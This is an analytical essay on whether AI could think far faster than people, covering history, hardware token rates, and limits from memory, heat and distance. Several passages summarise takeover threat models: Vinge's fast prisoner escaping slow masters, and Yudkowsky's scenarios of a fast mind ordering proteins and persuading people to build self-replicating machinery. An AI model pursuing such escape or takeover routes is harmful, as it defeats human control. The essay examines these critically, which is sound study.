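# The speed advantage of AI and what networks of fast AI systems could do

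## The argument and where it came from

The speed argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the fact that electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells fire. A machine that could think might therefore do so thousands, millions or even billions of times faster than a person. Writers who take this possibility seriously hope that groups of fast machines might work through problems in medicine or mathematics that would occupy human researchers for generations. They also fear that such machines might cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose, that is over before anyone understands that something is wrong. Mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and philosophers have contributed versions of the argument since about 1960.

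These writers seldom lay out the frightening version as a formal argument. Assembled from their various remarks, it has four premises:

1. Machine thinking can run far faster than human thinking.
2. Faster thinking brings faster change in the world.
3. Fast systems that interact with one another produce effects at their own pace.
4. Human response time, meaning the time people need to notice an event, understand it, decide and act, stays roughly fixed.

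Therefore a catastrophe could be over before people can act.

The conclusion compares two lengths of time, and a little algebra makes the comparison easier to inspect. Suppose that some chain of events requires an amount of thinking that would take a person the time *H*. Suppose that it also involves an amount of waiting, *W*, while an experiment finishes or somebody signs a form. If machines do the thinking *s* times faster than a person, the whole chain takes *H*/*s* + *W* of ordinary clock time. People are too late whenever

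*H*/*s* + *W* < *R*,

where *R* is their response time, counted from the start of the chain. Premise 1 makes *H*/*s* small. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that *W* does not swallow the gain. Premise 3 takes one large item out of *W*, since machines that deal only with other machines need not wait for people, and premise 4 keeps *R* where it is.

It follows that *s* need not be enormous. If an organisation takes a day to respond, machines 100 times faster than people could get through a month of thinking in a little over seven hours. But if *W* alone exceeds *R*, no value of *s* is high enough, which is the point of the common objection that the physical world is slow. Speed affects how much time is left to put things right, but none of the four premises explains why fast machines would do harm in the first place. The cause would have to be something else, such as a faulty instruction or a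 malicious user.

### Terms and conversions

The speed-up factor, *s*, is how many times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a person does. It depends on the task. A pocket calculator has an enormous factor for long division but none for writing a letter, because it can't write one. Multiplying clock time by *s* gives subjective time, which is how long a person would need for the same thinking. The term does not imply that the machine feels time pass.

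Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, produce text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Serial speed is how fast one system can take steps that each depend on the step before. A model writing a proof works serially, since line ten depends on line nine. Throughput is the total work done per second by all copies of a system. If one copy produces 100 tokens a second, a thousand copies have a throughput of 100,000 tokens a second, but each copy still takes just as long to finish its own proof.

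Latency is the delay between a request or signal and the response to it. A system can have high throughput and still have high latency. A container ship, for example, carries more letters than a motorcycle courier but takes longer to deliver them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents spend part of their time waiting for their tools, so an agent can work through a real task much more slowly than its model's token speed would suggest.

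| Speed-up factor | Clock time for a year of human thinking | Clock time for a century of human thinking | Subjective time that passes while people take ten minutes to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.65 days | 1 year | about 17 hours |
| 10,000 | about 53 minutes | 3.65 days | about 69 days |
| 1 million | about 32 seconds | about 53 minutes | about 19 years |
| 1 billion | about 0.03 seconds | about 3 seconds | about 19,000 years |

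The table converts speed factors into time. Whether any machine can reach the speeds in the lower rows is a separate question of physics and engineering. A "year" in the table means a year of thinking day and night. A human working year is shorter, at 2,000 hours, and a machine running at 10,000 times human speed would do that much work in 12 minutes.

### From Wiener to Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the problem of human slowness early and clearly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. Braking is useless if the car has already hit the wall, and so is criticism of a machine if it comes after the machine has finished.

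Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Later versions of the argument often drop this point. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. When a machine handles its incoming data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner's information is slower than his machinery, even though nothing in the factory is fast by electronic standards. Wiener's argument also didn't require machines cleverer than people. The learning programs of his day played only fair amateur chess, though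 at checkers they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to link up and act as one. He thought this would give them an advantage over human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". If the link were tight enough, he remarked, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He also foresaw electronic components "some million times as fast as a neuron" and giant strides in medicine every month. His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", was 1978.

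Three years later, Good (1965) introduced the field's best-known idea, the "intelligence explosion", in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The explosion comes from these improvements in design, although people often cite the passage alongside claims about speed. Good thought computers likely to gain an advantage of "say a million" over the brain in pulse rate, but noted that the brain does vastly more at once than any computer of the time. He inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, although he allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations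 than the brain uses. A millionfold advantage in component speed might therefore go largely into matching the brain's parallelism, leaving much less than a millionfold advantage in thinking.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a thought experiment to Pamela McCorduck for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He imagined two AIs, Sam and George, side by side and connected by a very high-bandwidth link. A visitor knocks on Sam and asks what the two are talking about. Fredkin supposed that in the time it took to knock and ask the question, Sam would probably have said more to George than all the people who ever lived had said in their lives, so Sam could only answer, "Things in general."

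Taken literally, this is an extreme claim about throughput. By a rough calculation, a hundred billion people, each speaking 15,000 words a day for thirty years, would produce about 16 billion billion words. If the visitor needs four seconds, Sam has to produce about four billion billion words a second to match that total. A person speaks two or three words a second, so even a Sam who talked a billion times faster, one word at a time, would fall short by a factor of more than a billion. The machines would therefore need Fredkin's wide band to send a huge number of messages at once.

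Fredkin also told McCorduck that what had taken humans and their society tens of thousands of years would be "a matter of hours" for artificial intelligences. Ten thousand years in ten hours implies a factor of about 9 million, and fifty thousand years in five hours implies nearly 90 million. He was assuming that the time had gone into thinking rather than into harvests, voyages and raising children. He added that if this happened at Stanford, immense power might suddenly belong to the Stanford AI laboratory and not to the United States.

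In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge brought these earlier ideas together. He predicted an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained why he expected fast thinking to produce fast change. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open up a comparable gap over humans. This is a good argument where the simulation is accurate, but when nobody knows enough to simulate something, it still has to be tested in the real world.

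Vinge offered a thought experiment against the engineer Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In it, a prisoner is locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, and the masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Three years for the prisoner is about a minute and a half for the masters, so they would hardly have begun to watch. But if an escape requires a reply from the masters, and they take one minute to send it, the prisoner waits almost two subjective years for each exchange. The experiment is therefore persuasive about the prisoner's ability to plan, but much less persuasive about any plan that depends on slow people.

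Vinge thought the best guesses about the future had to start from "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind rather than speed, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. He called the fast prisoner an example of "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after experiencing a thousand years of life as a dog.

### Faster, more numerous, better

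In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded Vinge's contrast into three types of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a short reference entry citing the book, defines the first type as one that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times the biological rate, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. (In the conversion table, five years of work at that rate takes about four and a half hours.) A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, and it improves as its members multiply or organise themselves better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other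 animals cannot.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter of the book, uses a simple example to show how speed and collective superintelligence differ. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. A collective needs a task that splits into parts, its members have to spend effort communicating, and it cannot finish any single part faster than a member can. The guide infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. It then considers a possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that one fast mind could take up varied approaches at different times. That is fair for a mind flexible enough to do so, but speeding up a mind with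 a blind spot would presumably not remove the blind spot.

The same guide observes that companies, governments and academic fields, the nearest existing things to collective intelligences, move slowly relative to the people in them, which is a reason for caution here. A shop employee can stop a thief at once, but only because the company has already spent months or years working out its procedures. In the discussion below the guide, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. This settles little, because he had not published the count and others replied that the easy discoveries are made first. Still, nobody in the exchange could point to a case where a thousandfold increase in researchers had led to a thousandfold increase in discoveries.

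The three forms require different evidence, which matters for the speed argument. The claim that machines can think faster than people is about serial speed. A company that runs a million copies of a model and gets a century of work done overnight has demonstrated throughput, but every chain of reasoning in the result may be short enough for one person to finish in a week. Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things. That seems right for a fast mind of human quality, which could spend subjective centuries designing a better one, but it is hard to believe of Vinge's sped-up dog mind.

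The largest speed multiples in this literature come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". These geniuses would never sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares count improvements in the quality of thought separately, so they keep Bostrom's distinctions while adding the advantages together. They argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, citing the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The conquistadors' advantage lay in technology and strategy rather than speed of thought,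 so the example supports the general point but not the importance of speed in particular.

The speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares actually derive, by comparing transistors with neurons, is 10,000, and they present it as a point about what is possible in principle. A speedup of a billion is 100,000 times greater. At 10,000, people would have 53 minutes to respond to each year of machine thinking. At a billion, they would have 0.03 seconds.

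## How much faster machines think

The factor of 10,000 comes from comparing the firing rate of nerve cells with the clock rate of computer chips. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. A chip works in step with an internal clock that ticks billions of times a second. A billion ticks to a hundred firings is a ratio of 10 million. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 ticks for the work of one firing, which leaves 10,000. But a thought takes many firings in a brain and many ticks in a machine, and neither number can be inferred from the two rates.

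### Counting the steps in a token

A large language model has about 100 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of learned numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. No layer can start until the one before it has finished. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil counts about 200 of these multiplications, known as matrix multiplications, that must happen one after another for a single token.

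He then looked at how long one matrix multiplication takes on the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made by NVIDIA that AI companies used widely at the time. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With these delays and the overhead of starting a job, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds. At 200 of these per token, the model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token, or 50 tokens a second. The clock ticks 28 million times per token, which cancels most of its speed advantage over the neuron.

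That figure described ordinary practice in January 2024, but faster speeds were physically possible even then. At 4.5 microseconds a step, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, giving about 1,100 tokens a second. Running that fast would leave most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle.

Erdil also compared total computing power. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about the same as NVIDIA's later H100 chip, although the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. A leading model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations to produce a token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and he proposed comparing the operations per second of all AIs with those of all humans. That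 would be a reasonable measure of how much thinking goes on in the world, but whether people have time to react depends on serial speed instead.

One reader of the post objected that the interval between a neuron's firings doesn't correspond to any useful piece of thought either, so the comparison is unfair to both sides. Erdil agreed, and took this as a reason to drop the comparison.

The same reader then compared output per hour. Fifty tokens a second is about five lines of computer code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, which the reader put at easily 100 times what an average developer writes. Running around the clock, the model could write about 150 million lines a year. The reader admitted that the models of the day could produce little except routine code. The comparison is also uneven, because a developer's hour includes reading, testing and deciding what to write, while the model's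 includes only typing. Erdil compared only typing speeds. The model writes about 20 words a second, roughly 20 times as fast as a quick typist, whereas computers multiply large numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people do.

Another reader gave up the clock-rate calculation but still expected a smaller speedup. He thought an AI would someday be able to do everything a company founder does, from looking up tax law to drafting job advertisements, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where the work involves waiting for other people. Erdil thought something like this was plausible if the AI had unlimited hardware, but he attributed the gain to throughput and better software. So people who disagreed about neurons and clock rates still gave estimates within roughly a factor of ten of one another, all far below a millionfold speedup.

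### Token rates in late 2026

Ordinary services are still not much faster than Erdil's 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on special chips, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, gives 68.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a newsletter item from August 2026, lists the Chinese model at 78.1.

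The speed also depends on who runs the model. Alderson, a software developer, found companies serving GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. Customers can also pay extra for speed. According to *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article on OpenAI's plans, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 ran at about 150 tokens a second in mid-2026. But fast modes can slow down, and SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reported that an earlier Opus version's had slipped to about 70 tokens a second, only 1.75 times the standard rate. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it as up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and says customers can get up to 2.5 times that speed for twice the price.

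Memory explains most of these numbers. Before a model can produce a token, the chips have to move its weights from memory to the arithmetic circuits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips that can move 576 terabytes a second. In theory, one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs, it found that the chips achieved about 30% of that transfer rate and that fixed delays, such as communication between chips, added 5 milliseconds per token. Those figures imply about 8 milliseconds per token, or 125 tokens a second.

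Operators recover some of the time with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the rate of generation for a fixed number of users. It also relaxes the limit Erdil calculated, because several tokens can now share one pass of 200 steps.

Specialised chips address the memory problem directly. The chip company Cerebras makes its processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 900,000 small cores and memory right beside them. Cerebras (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, up to 750 times a second. OpenAI has also designed a chip, Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis reported that it exceeded 700 tokens a second for a single user on the older DeepSeek R1 model. TechRadar's *OpenAI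 lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* cautions that OpenAI supplied the published figures and that mass production will not start in earnest until 2027. GPUs can also run faster than they usually do. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, claims that GPT-6 Astra can run at up to eight times the standard rate on NVIDIA's ordinary data-centre chips. In December Cerebras and NVIDIA announced a combined system in which GPUs process the prompt and wafers generate the answer.

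The fastest machine, from the start-up Taalas, trades flexibility for speed by building a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip, so that it doesn't have to fetch them. Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion weights. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the model dates from July 2024 and that Taalas has compressed its weights aggressively. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter review, reports that a simulated multi-chip version runs DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of these high figures come from companies promoting their own products, and customers will often get less than a speed advertised as "up to" some number.

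### How fast could a model get?

Comparing a model's token rate with human speech gives a rough measure of its speed advantage. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second is about 30 times faster. At 750 tokens a second the factor is 225, and at 17,000 it is about 5,100. The factor also depends on which human activity is used for comparison. A model producing 100 tokens a second is 75 times faster than a typist who manages one word a second, but 19 times faster than a silent reader at four words a second.

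The calculation also works in reverse, from a speed-up factor to the time a machine would have for each token and, with Erdil's 200 dependent steps per token, for each step. Because nothing travels faster than light, the last column sets an upper limit on how far apart the parts involved in one step can be.

| Speed-up over speech | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time per dependent step | Distance light travels in one step |
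|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 10 milliseconds | 50 microseconds | 15 km |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 0.3 milliseconds | 1.5 microseconds | 450 m |
| 1 million | 3.3 million | 0.3 microseconds | 1.5 nanoseconds | 45 cm |
| 1 billion | 3.3 billion | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1.5 picoseconds | 0.45 mm |

A large model can't reach a thousandfold speed-up on A100s, which need 4.5 microseconds for the smallest multiplication, but other chips could make it possible. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which Erdil would count as 64 steps, so Taalas's chip takes about 0.9 microseconds per step. If the simulation for DeepSeek R1 is right, the same approach would give that much larger model a speed-up of about 3,600 times.

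At a speedup of a million, each step gets 1.5 nanoseconds, or about two ticks of the A100's clock. Fetching one number from the nearest memory takes 30 ticks, so a machine this fast can't fetch its weights and must instead give each weight its own circuit. One of Erdil's readers, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed such a machine. He calculated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 contains. He put the brain's effective clock at a thousand ticks a second and concluded that the machine could run a million times faster than the brain.

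Erdil replied that a network with 10^15 multipliers, closer to the size of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, which would limit a common clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. That is 300 times the brain's rate by the engineer's figures. The engineer answered that the machine doesn't need a common clock. He would spread the circuits over some 10,000 chips, give each layer its own cluster, and connect the clusters with optical links. Erdil objected that the delay would then lengthen the time per token instead.

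Both have a point, as dividing the silicon among the 200 steps shows. For the model with 175 billion weights, each step gets a square of silicon about 1.2 metres across. Light crosses it in about 4 nanoseconds, which limits the speed-up over speech to roughly 360,000. For the brain-sized network, each step gets a square nearly 100 metres across, and the limit falls to about 5,000. These limits leave no time for arithmetic, though stacking the silicon in three dimensions would raise them. The engineer also assumed about ten ticks per layer, which requires a clock of 6 to 10 billion ticks a second. Another participant put the practical limit for silicon near 5 billion. A factor of a million therefore looks just about conceivable for a model of modest size on hardware that nobody has built. The engineer thought nobody would build it, because slower machines that share their circuits among many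 users earn more from the same silicon.

A billionfold speedup would leave less than 2 picoseconds for each step, while a single tick of a 5 GHz clock takes 200. Faster transistors wouldn't be enough, because all the parts involved in a step would still have to fit within half a millimetre. The machine would need a radically different design that either takes far fewer dependent steps for the same thought or fits a whole layer into that space. Physics may permit such a design, but nobody in this debate has described one or supported the billionfold figure with calculations comparable to those for smaller speedups.

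### From tokens to finished tasks

All these factors treat a token as a unit of thought, but models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. In an index of coding agents by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score and used fewer tokens than any other agent. At the same token rate, a model that needs half as many tokens finishes in half the time.

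Models also do some of their thinking without writing anything down. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how much in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields, and used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in writing. They estimated how long each problem would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, basing some times on existing data and small trials with people and others on an AI model's estimates. They then fitted a curve of success rate against human time to find the time at which each model succeeds on half the problems.

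GPT-5.5 solves half of the problems that take people about three minutes. If it needs one second to read such a problem and give a short answer, it is 180 times faster than a person on the ones it gets right. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed to solve a problem. By that measure, GPT-5.5 reaches the same 50% success rate at about 1,500 tokens. A model that wrote 1,500 tokens at 100 a second would take 15 seconds and be only 12 times faster than a person. The speed-up on a three-minute problem can therefore vary fifteenfold at the same token rate.

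Ward and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since forcing a short answer may hurt the performance of a model trained to reason in writing. But some of the problems test factual recall, and a person who spends three minutes looking for a fact isn't reasoning for three minutes. The length of problem that models can solve without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days (with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, which a model has to produce one token after another, so the token rate still matters a good deal on hard problems.

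The time a machine needs to finish a task as well as a person would is a better measure, because it includes both the wasted tokens and the silent work. The results must be of equal quality, which reports of speed often overlook. GitLab, which makes a software development platform, found that GPT-6 Astra completed a typical run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 42.7% fewer tokens. But Astra's changes passed the tests on 63.3% of the tasks, against 76.7% for Sol. If "43.4% faster" means 43.4% less time, Astra still took about 31% less time per solved task. But somebody has to find and repair the extra failures, which could easily use up the time saved.

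Cerebras published a fairer comparison because it ran the same model with the same weights on two kinds of hardware. Its chips generate tokens up to 14 times faster than the standard service. On a sample of professional assignments in law, finance and engineering, matched for quality, the faster version finished 5.6 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it finished 6.9 times faster. If token generation ran 14 times faster throughout, it must have taken about 88% of the original time on the assignments and 92% on the exam. The rest of the time went to work that didn't speed up, such as running tools. Even if token generation were instant, the assignments would finish only about nine times faster.

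The speed-up factor also changes with the difficulty of the task. In 1997, a chess program on a home computer could beat nearly everyone at fast games. In a discussion below his post, Erdil argued that the program could also have matched the world's best players, but only with orders of magnitude more time than they took, so it was slower than they were at that level. Another reader doubted that more time would have been enough, because strong players used extra time better than the programs did and pulled further ahead in games where both sides had days for each move. Models may show the same pattern wherever they solve hard problems by trying a very large number of possibilities.

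### Many copies or one fast copy

An operator with a roomful of chips can use them to run many copies of a model or to run fewer copies faster. The chips read the weights once for each round of tokens, however many users are waiting, so sharing the round among many users adds little time. In Epoch AI's calculation, before corrections for real hardware, a single user with a whole rack would get about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, each would still get about 770, and the rack's throughput would be nearly 600 times higher. Beyond that point the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, so at 2,000 users the throughput stays the same and each user gets about 330.

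An operator who runs a single copy on the rack therefore gives up more than 99% of its output for a 50% increase in speed. This is why companies charge so much for fast modes, and why the throughput of the world's AI hardware is far more impressive than its speed. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's newest chips, as of the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the prompts. That is as much as 150 million to 6 billion people talking at once. The estimate assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, which is only about ten times the speed of speech.

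Using more chips for each copy of a model makes it faster but reduces the total output of those chips. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's rule that the hardware for *k*³ copies of a model can instead run one copy *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, an operator gives up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times faster, and total output falls to a fifth. Aschenbrenner forecast that by about 2027 there would be enough chips for the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Starting from machines at about 5 times human speed, he estimated that a company could instead run a million of them at about 100 times human speed.

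His numbers are slightly inconsistent. A footnote defines the 100 million as the output of that many people, each thinking 100 tokens a minute. Machines running at 5 times human speed would need only 20 million copies to match that output, and the rule would turn these into 160,000 fast copies rather than a million. That many copies would still be a very large research staff, so the error does little to weaken his argument.

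Aschenbrenner's forecast of serial speed has held up well. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 450 times faster than he assumed a human thinks. But he also forecast automated researchers, and a high token rate doesn't make a model one. He expected the larger gains in speed to come from better algorithms. A year after GPT-4's release, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from Google, ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 and had similar scores on reasoning tests. Gains like this make every copy of a model faster without reducing the number of copies that can run.

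Steinhardt's rule may also stop working sooner than Aschenbrenner hoped. He wrote that in theory it holds for *k* of 100 or more. At *k* = 100, it would turn a million copies into a single copy 10,000 times faster. But when an operator splits a model over several GPUs, the chips have to exchange results at the end of every layer. Cerebras explains that each added chip makes that exchange take longer while leaving less work for each chip, so past a certain point more hardware slows the model down. Cerebras sells an alternative to this setup, so it has an interest in making the argument, but Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 milliseconds also limits the speedup. A model with that delay can't make more than 200 passes a second on any number of chips.

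### Heat and distance

A machine that does the same computation a million times faster uses a million times the power. A year of thought would take the same amount of energy, but the machine would have to draw that energy and shed the heat in 32 seconds. A brain sped up this much would draw 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts. If the common estimate of the brain's computation is right, an H100 does roughly as many operations per second on 700 watts, so a millionfold speed-up on that hardware would take 700 megawatts. A billionfold speed-up would take 700 gigawatts, the output of about 700 large nuclear reactors. Better chips would lower these figures, but they would have to be thousands of times more efficient before a billionfold speed-up was practical.

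Heat is also why engineers can't simply raise clock speeds. Processors reached 3 billion ticks a second in 2002, and the fastest commercial chips have only about doubled that since. One defender of the clock-rate argument nevertheless thought the way chips handle heat left room for a large speed-up. He estimated that a working chip gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, a ratio of 100,000. On this view, biology has kept the brain far below the speeds that physics permits, and silicon could run the brain's computations much faster once somebody knew how to write them. That seems right within limits, but his figure counts only a piece of silicon one millimetre thick and omits the metal, fans and pipes that carry the heat away, which take up far more space than the chip. He also assumes that silicon can do the brain's work with the same energy, when by Erdil's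 numbers it currently needs 35 times as much.

A machine's parts are easier to cool when they are far apart, but they must be close together to exchange signals quickly. Meeting both demands gets harder as the machine gets faster. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a one-way signal halfway round the Earth takes 0.1 seconds. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person, that is a wait of under two minutes. For one a million times faster it is 28 hours, and for one a billion times faster it is more than three years. At a billion times human speed, a signal crossing a data centre 300 metres long would take 25 subjective minutes. A mind that fast would have to be tiny or do most of its thinking in separate parts, and the same delays would limit how any group of such minds could work together.

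## Whether faster thinking makes the world change faster

In the formula *H*/*s* + *W*, faster machines shrink only the first term, the time spent thinking. The waiting time, *W*, covers everything else, such as the time it takes for a courier to deliver something or for a cell to divide. The disagreement over whether fast machines would transform the world quickly is mostly about how much of *W* they could eliminate.

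### The case for rapid change

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and described how it might gain the means to act on the physical world. It works out how proteins fold, designs proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines, and emails the designs to laboratories that make proteins to order. Then it persuades somebody to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The tiny machines build better ones until the mind has what Yudkowsky called "rapid infrastructure", tools that act on the world about as fast as it thinks. He guessed that this might take a week, in which the mind could do about 19,000 years of human thinking.

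Laboratories and couriers take up nearly the whole week, so they are the bottleneck in the scenario. Yudkowsky claims that a mind with millennia to plan needs to get through it only once. But if the first batch of proteins fails, the mind has to wait another week, and fifty failures would take about a year. He answered that a mind with so much time would find better routes than he could. It probably would, but the mind can't learn how an untested molecule behaves by thinking longer unless it can calculate that accurately.

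Predicting protein shapes, the problem he chose, has since provided a partial test. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, but it was trained on some 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent five decades working out.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a film clip to convey the difference in speed. He tells people that transistors switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire, so a machine making decisions at that pace would see people much as people see plants or rocks. Then he shows a clip in extreme slow motion, filmed from a train pulling into a station, in which the waiting passengers hardly move. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed half of them the clip. His impression was that those who saw it spent longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. This suggests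 that the clip is persuasive, but not that it is accurate.

Critch put the slowdown at about 100 times. One viewer calculated from the frame rates (1,300 a second in filming, 50 in playback) that it was closer to 26. If anything, the correction helps Critch's argument, because current models already write about 26 times faster than people talk. But a fast mind would also see its own drones and robot arms moving slowly. Another reader noted that the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so flying a drone 100 times faster takes about 10,000 times the energy. Critch's defenders replied that a mind 100 times faster than its rivals is like an army whose enemy gets only four days a year to think. They added that it could phone thousands of people at once, give each its full attention and hire whatever workers it needs. That would be a real advantage, although each call would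 still last as long as the person at the other end took to talk.

Fast machines could also remove much of the delay in ordinary business. Suppose an order for a spare part has to cross five desks, and waits a day at each for ten minutes' work. Processing it takes five days, but only 50 minutes of work. Machines at all five desks would finish in seconds, mostly because they would be free when the order arrived. If the part then spends three weeks at sea, the customer gets it after 21 days instead of 26. Faster planning might save even more time. When a port closes, fast machines could reroute every ship and lorry in a company's network before the first lorry reached the port.

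A fast mind might also need less information than people do. Yudkowsky made this case in a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), about a human race with an average IQ of 140 that lives inside a computer simulation. The slow beings outside send it a video by making stars flicker, one bit a second. Each frame has about 4 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next one starts ten years later. The humans study each frame for a decade and work out much of the physics of the outside universe from the first few. Eventually they talk their way onto the outsiders' internet and order self-assembling machines by post. The time from first conversation to takeover is three days for the outsiders and half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about 60 billion.

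Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. In theory, each new bit of data can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, and human science comes nowhere near that. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of an apple falling would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The theoretical limit is real, and it leaves plenty of room for improvement where a few simple laws produce all the data, as in physics. It leaves less in medicine, where the way a particular patient's liver breaks down a new drug depends on accidents of evolution and inheritance that can't be inferred from a falling apple.

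### Thinkism and the slow spread of technology

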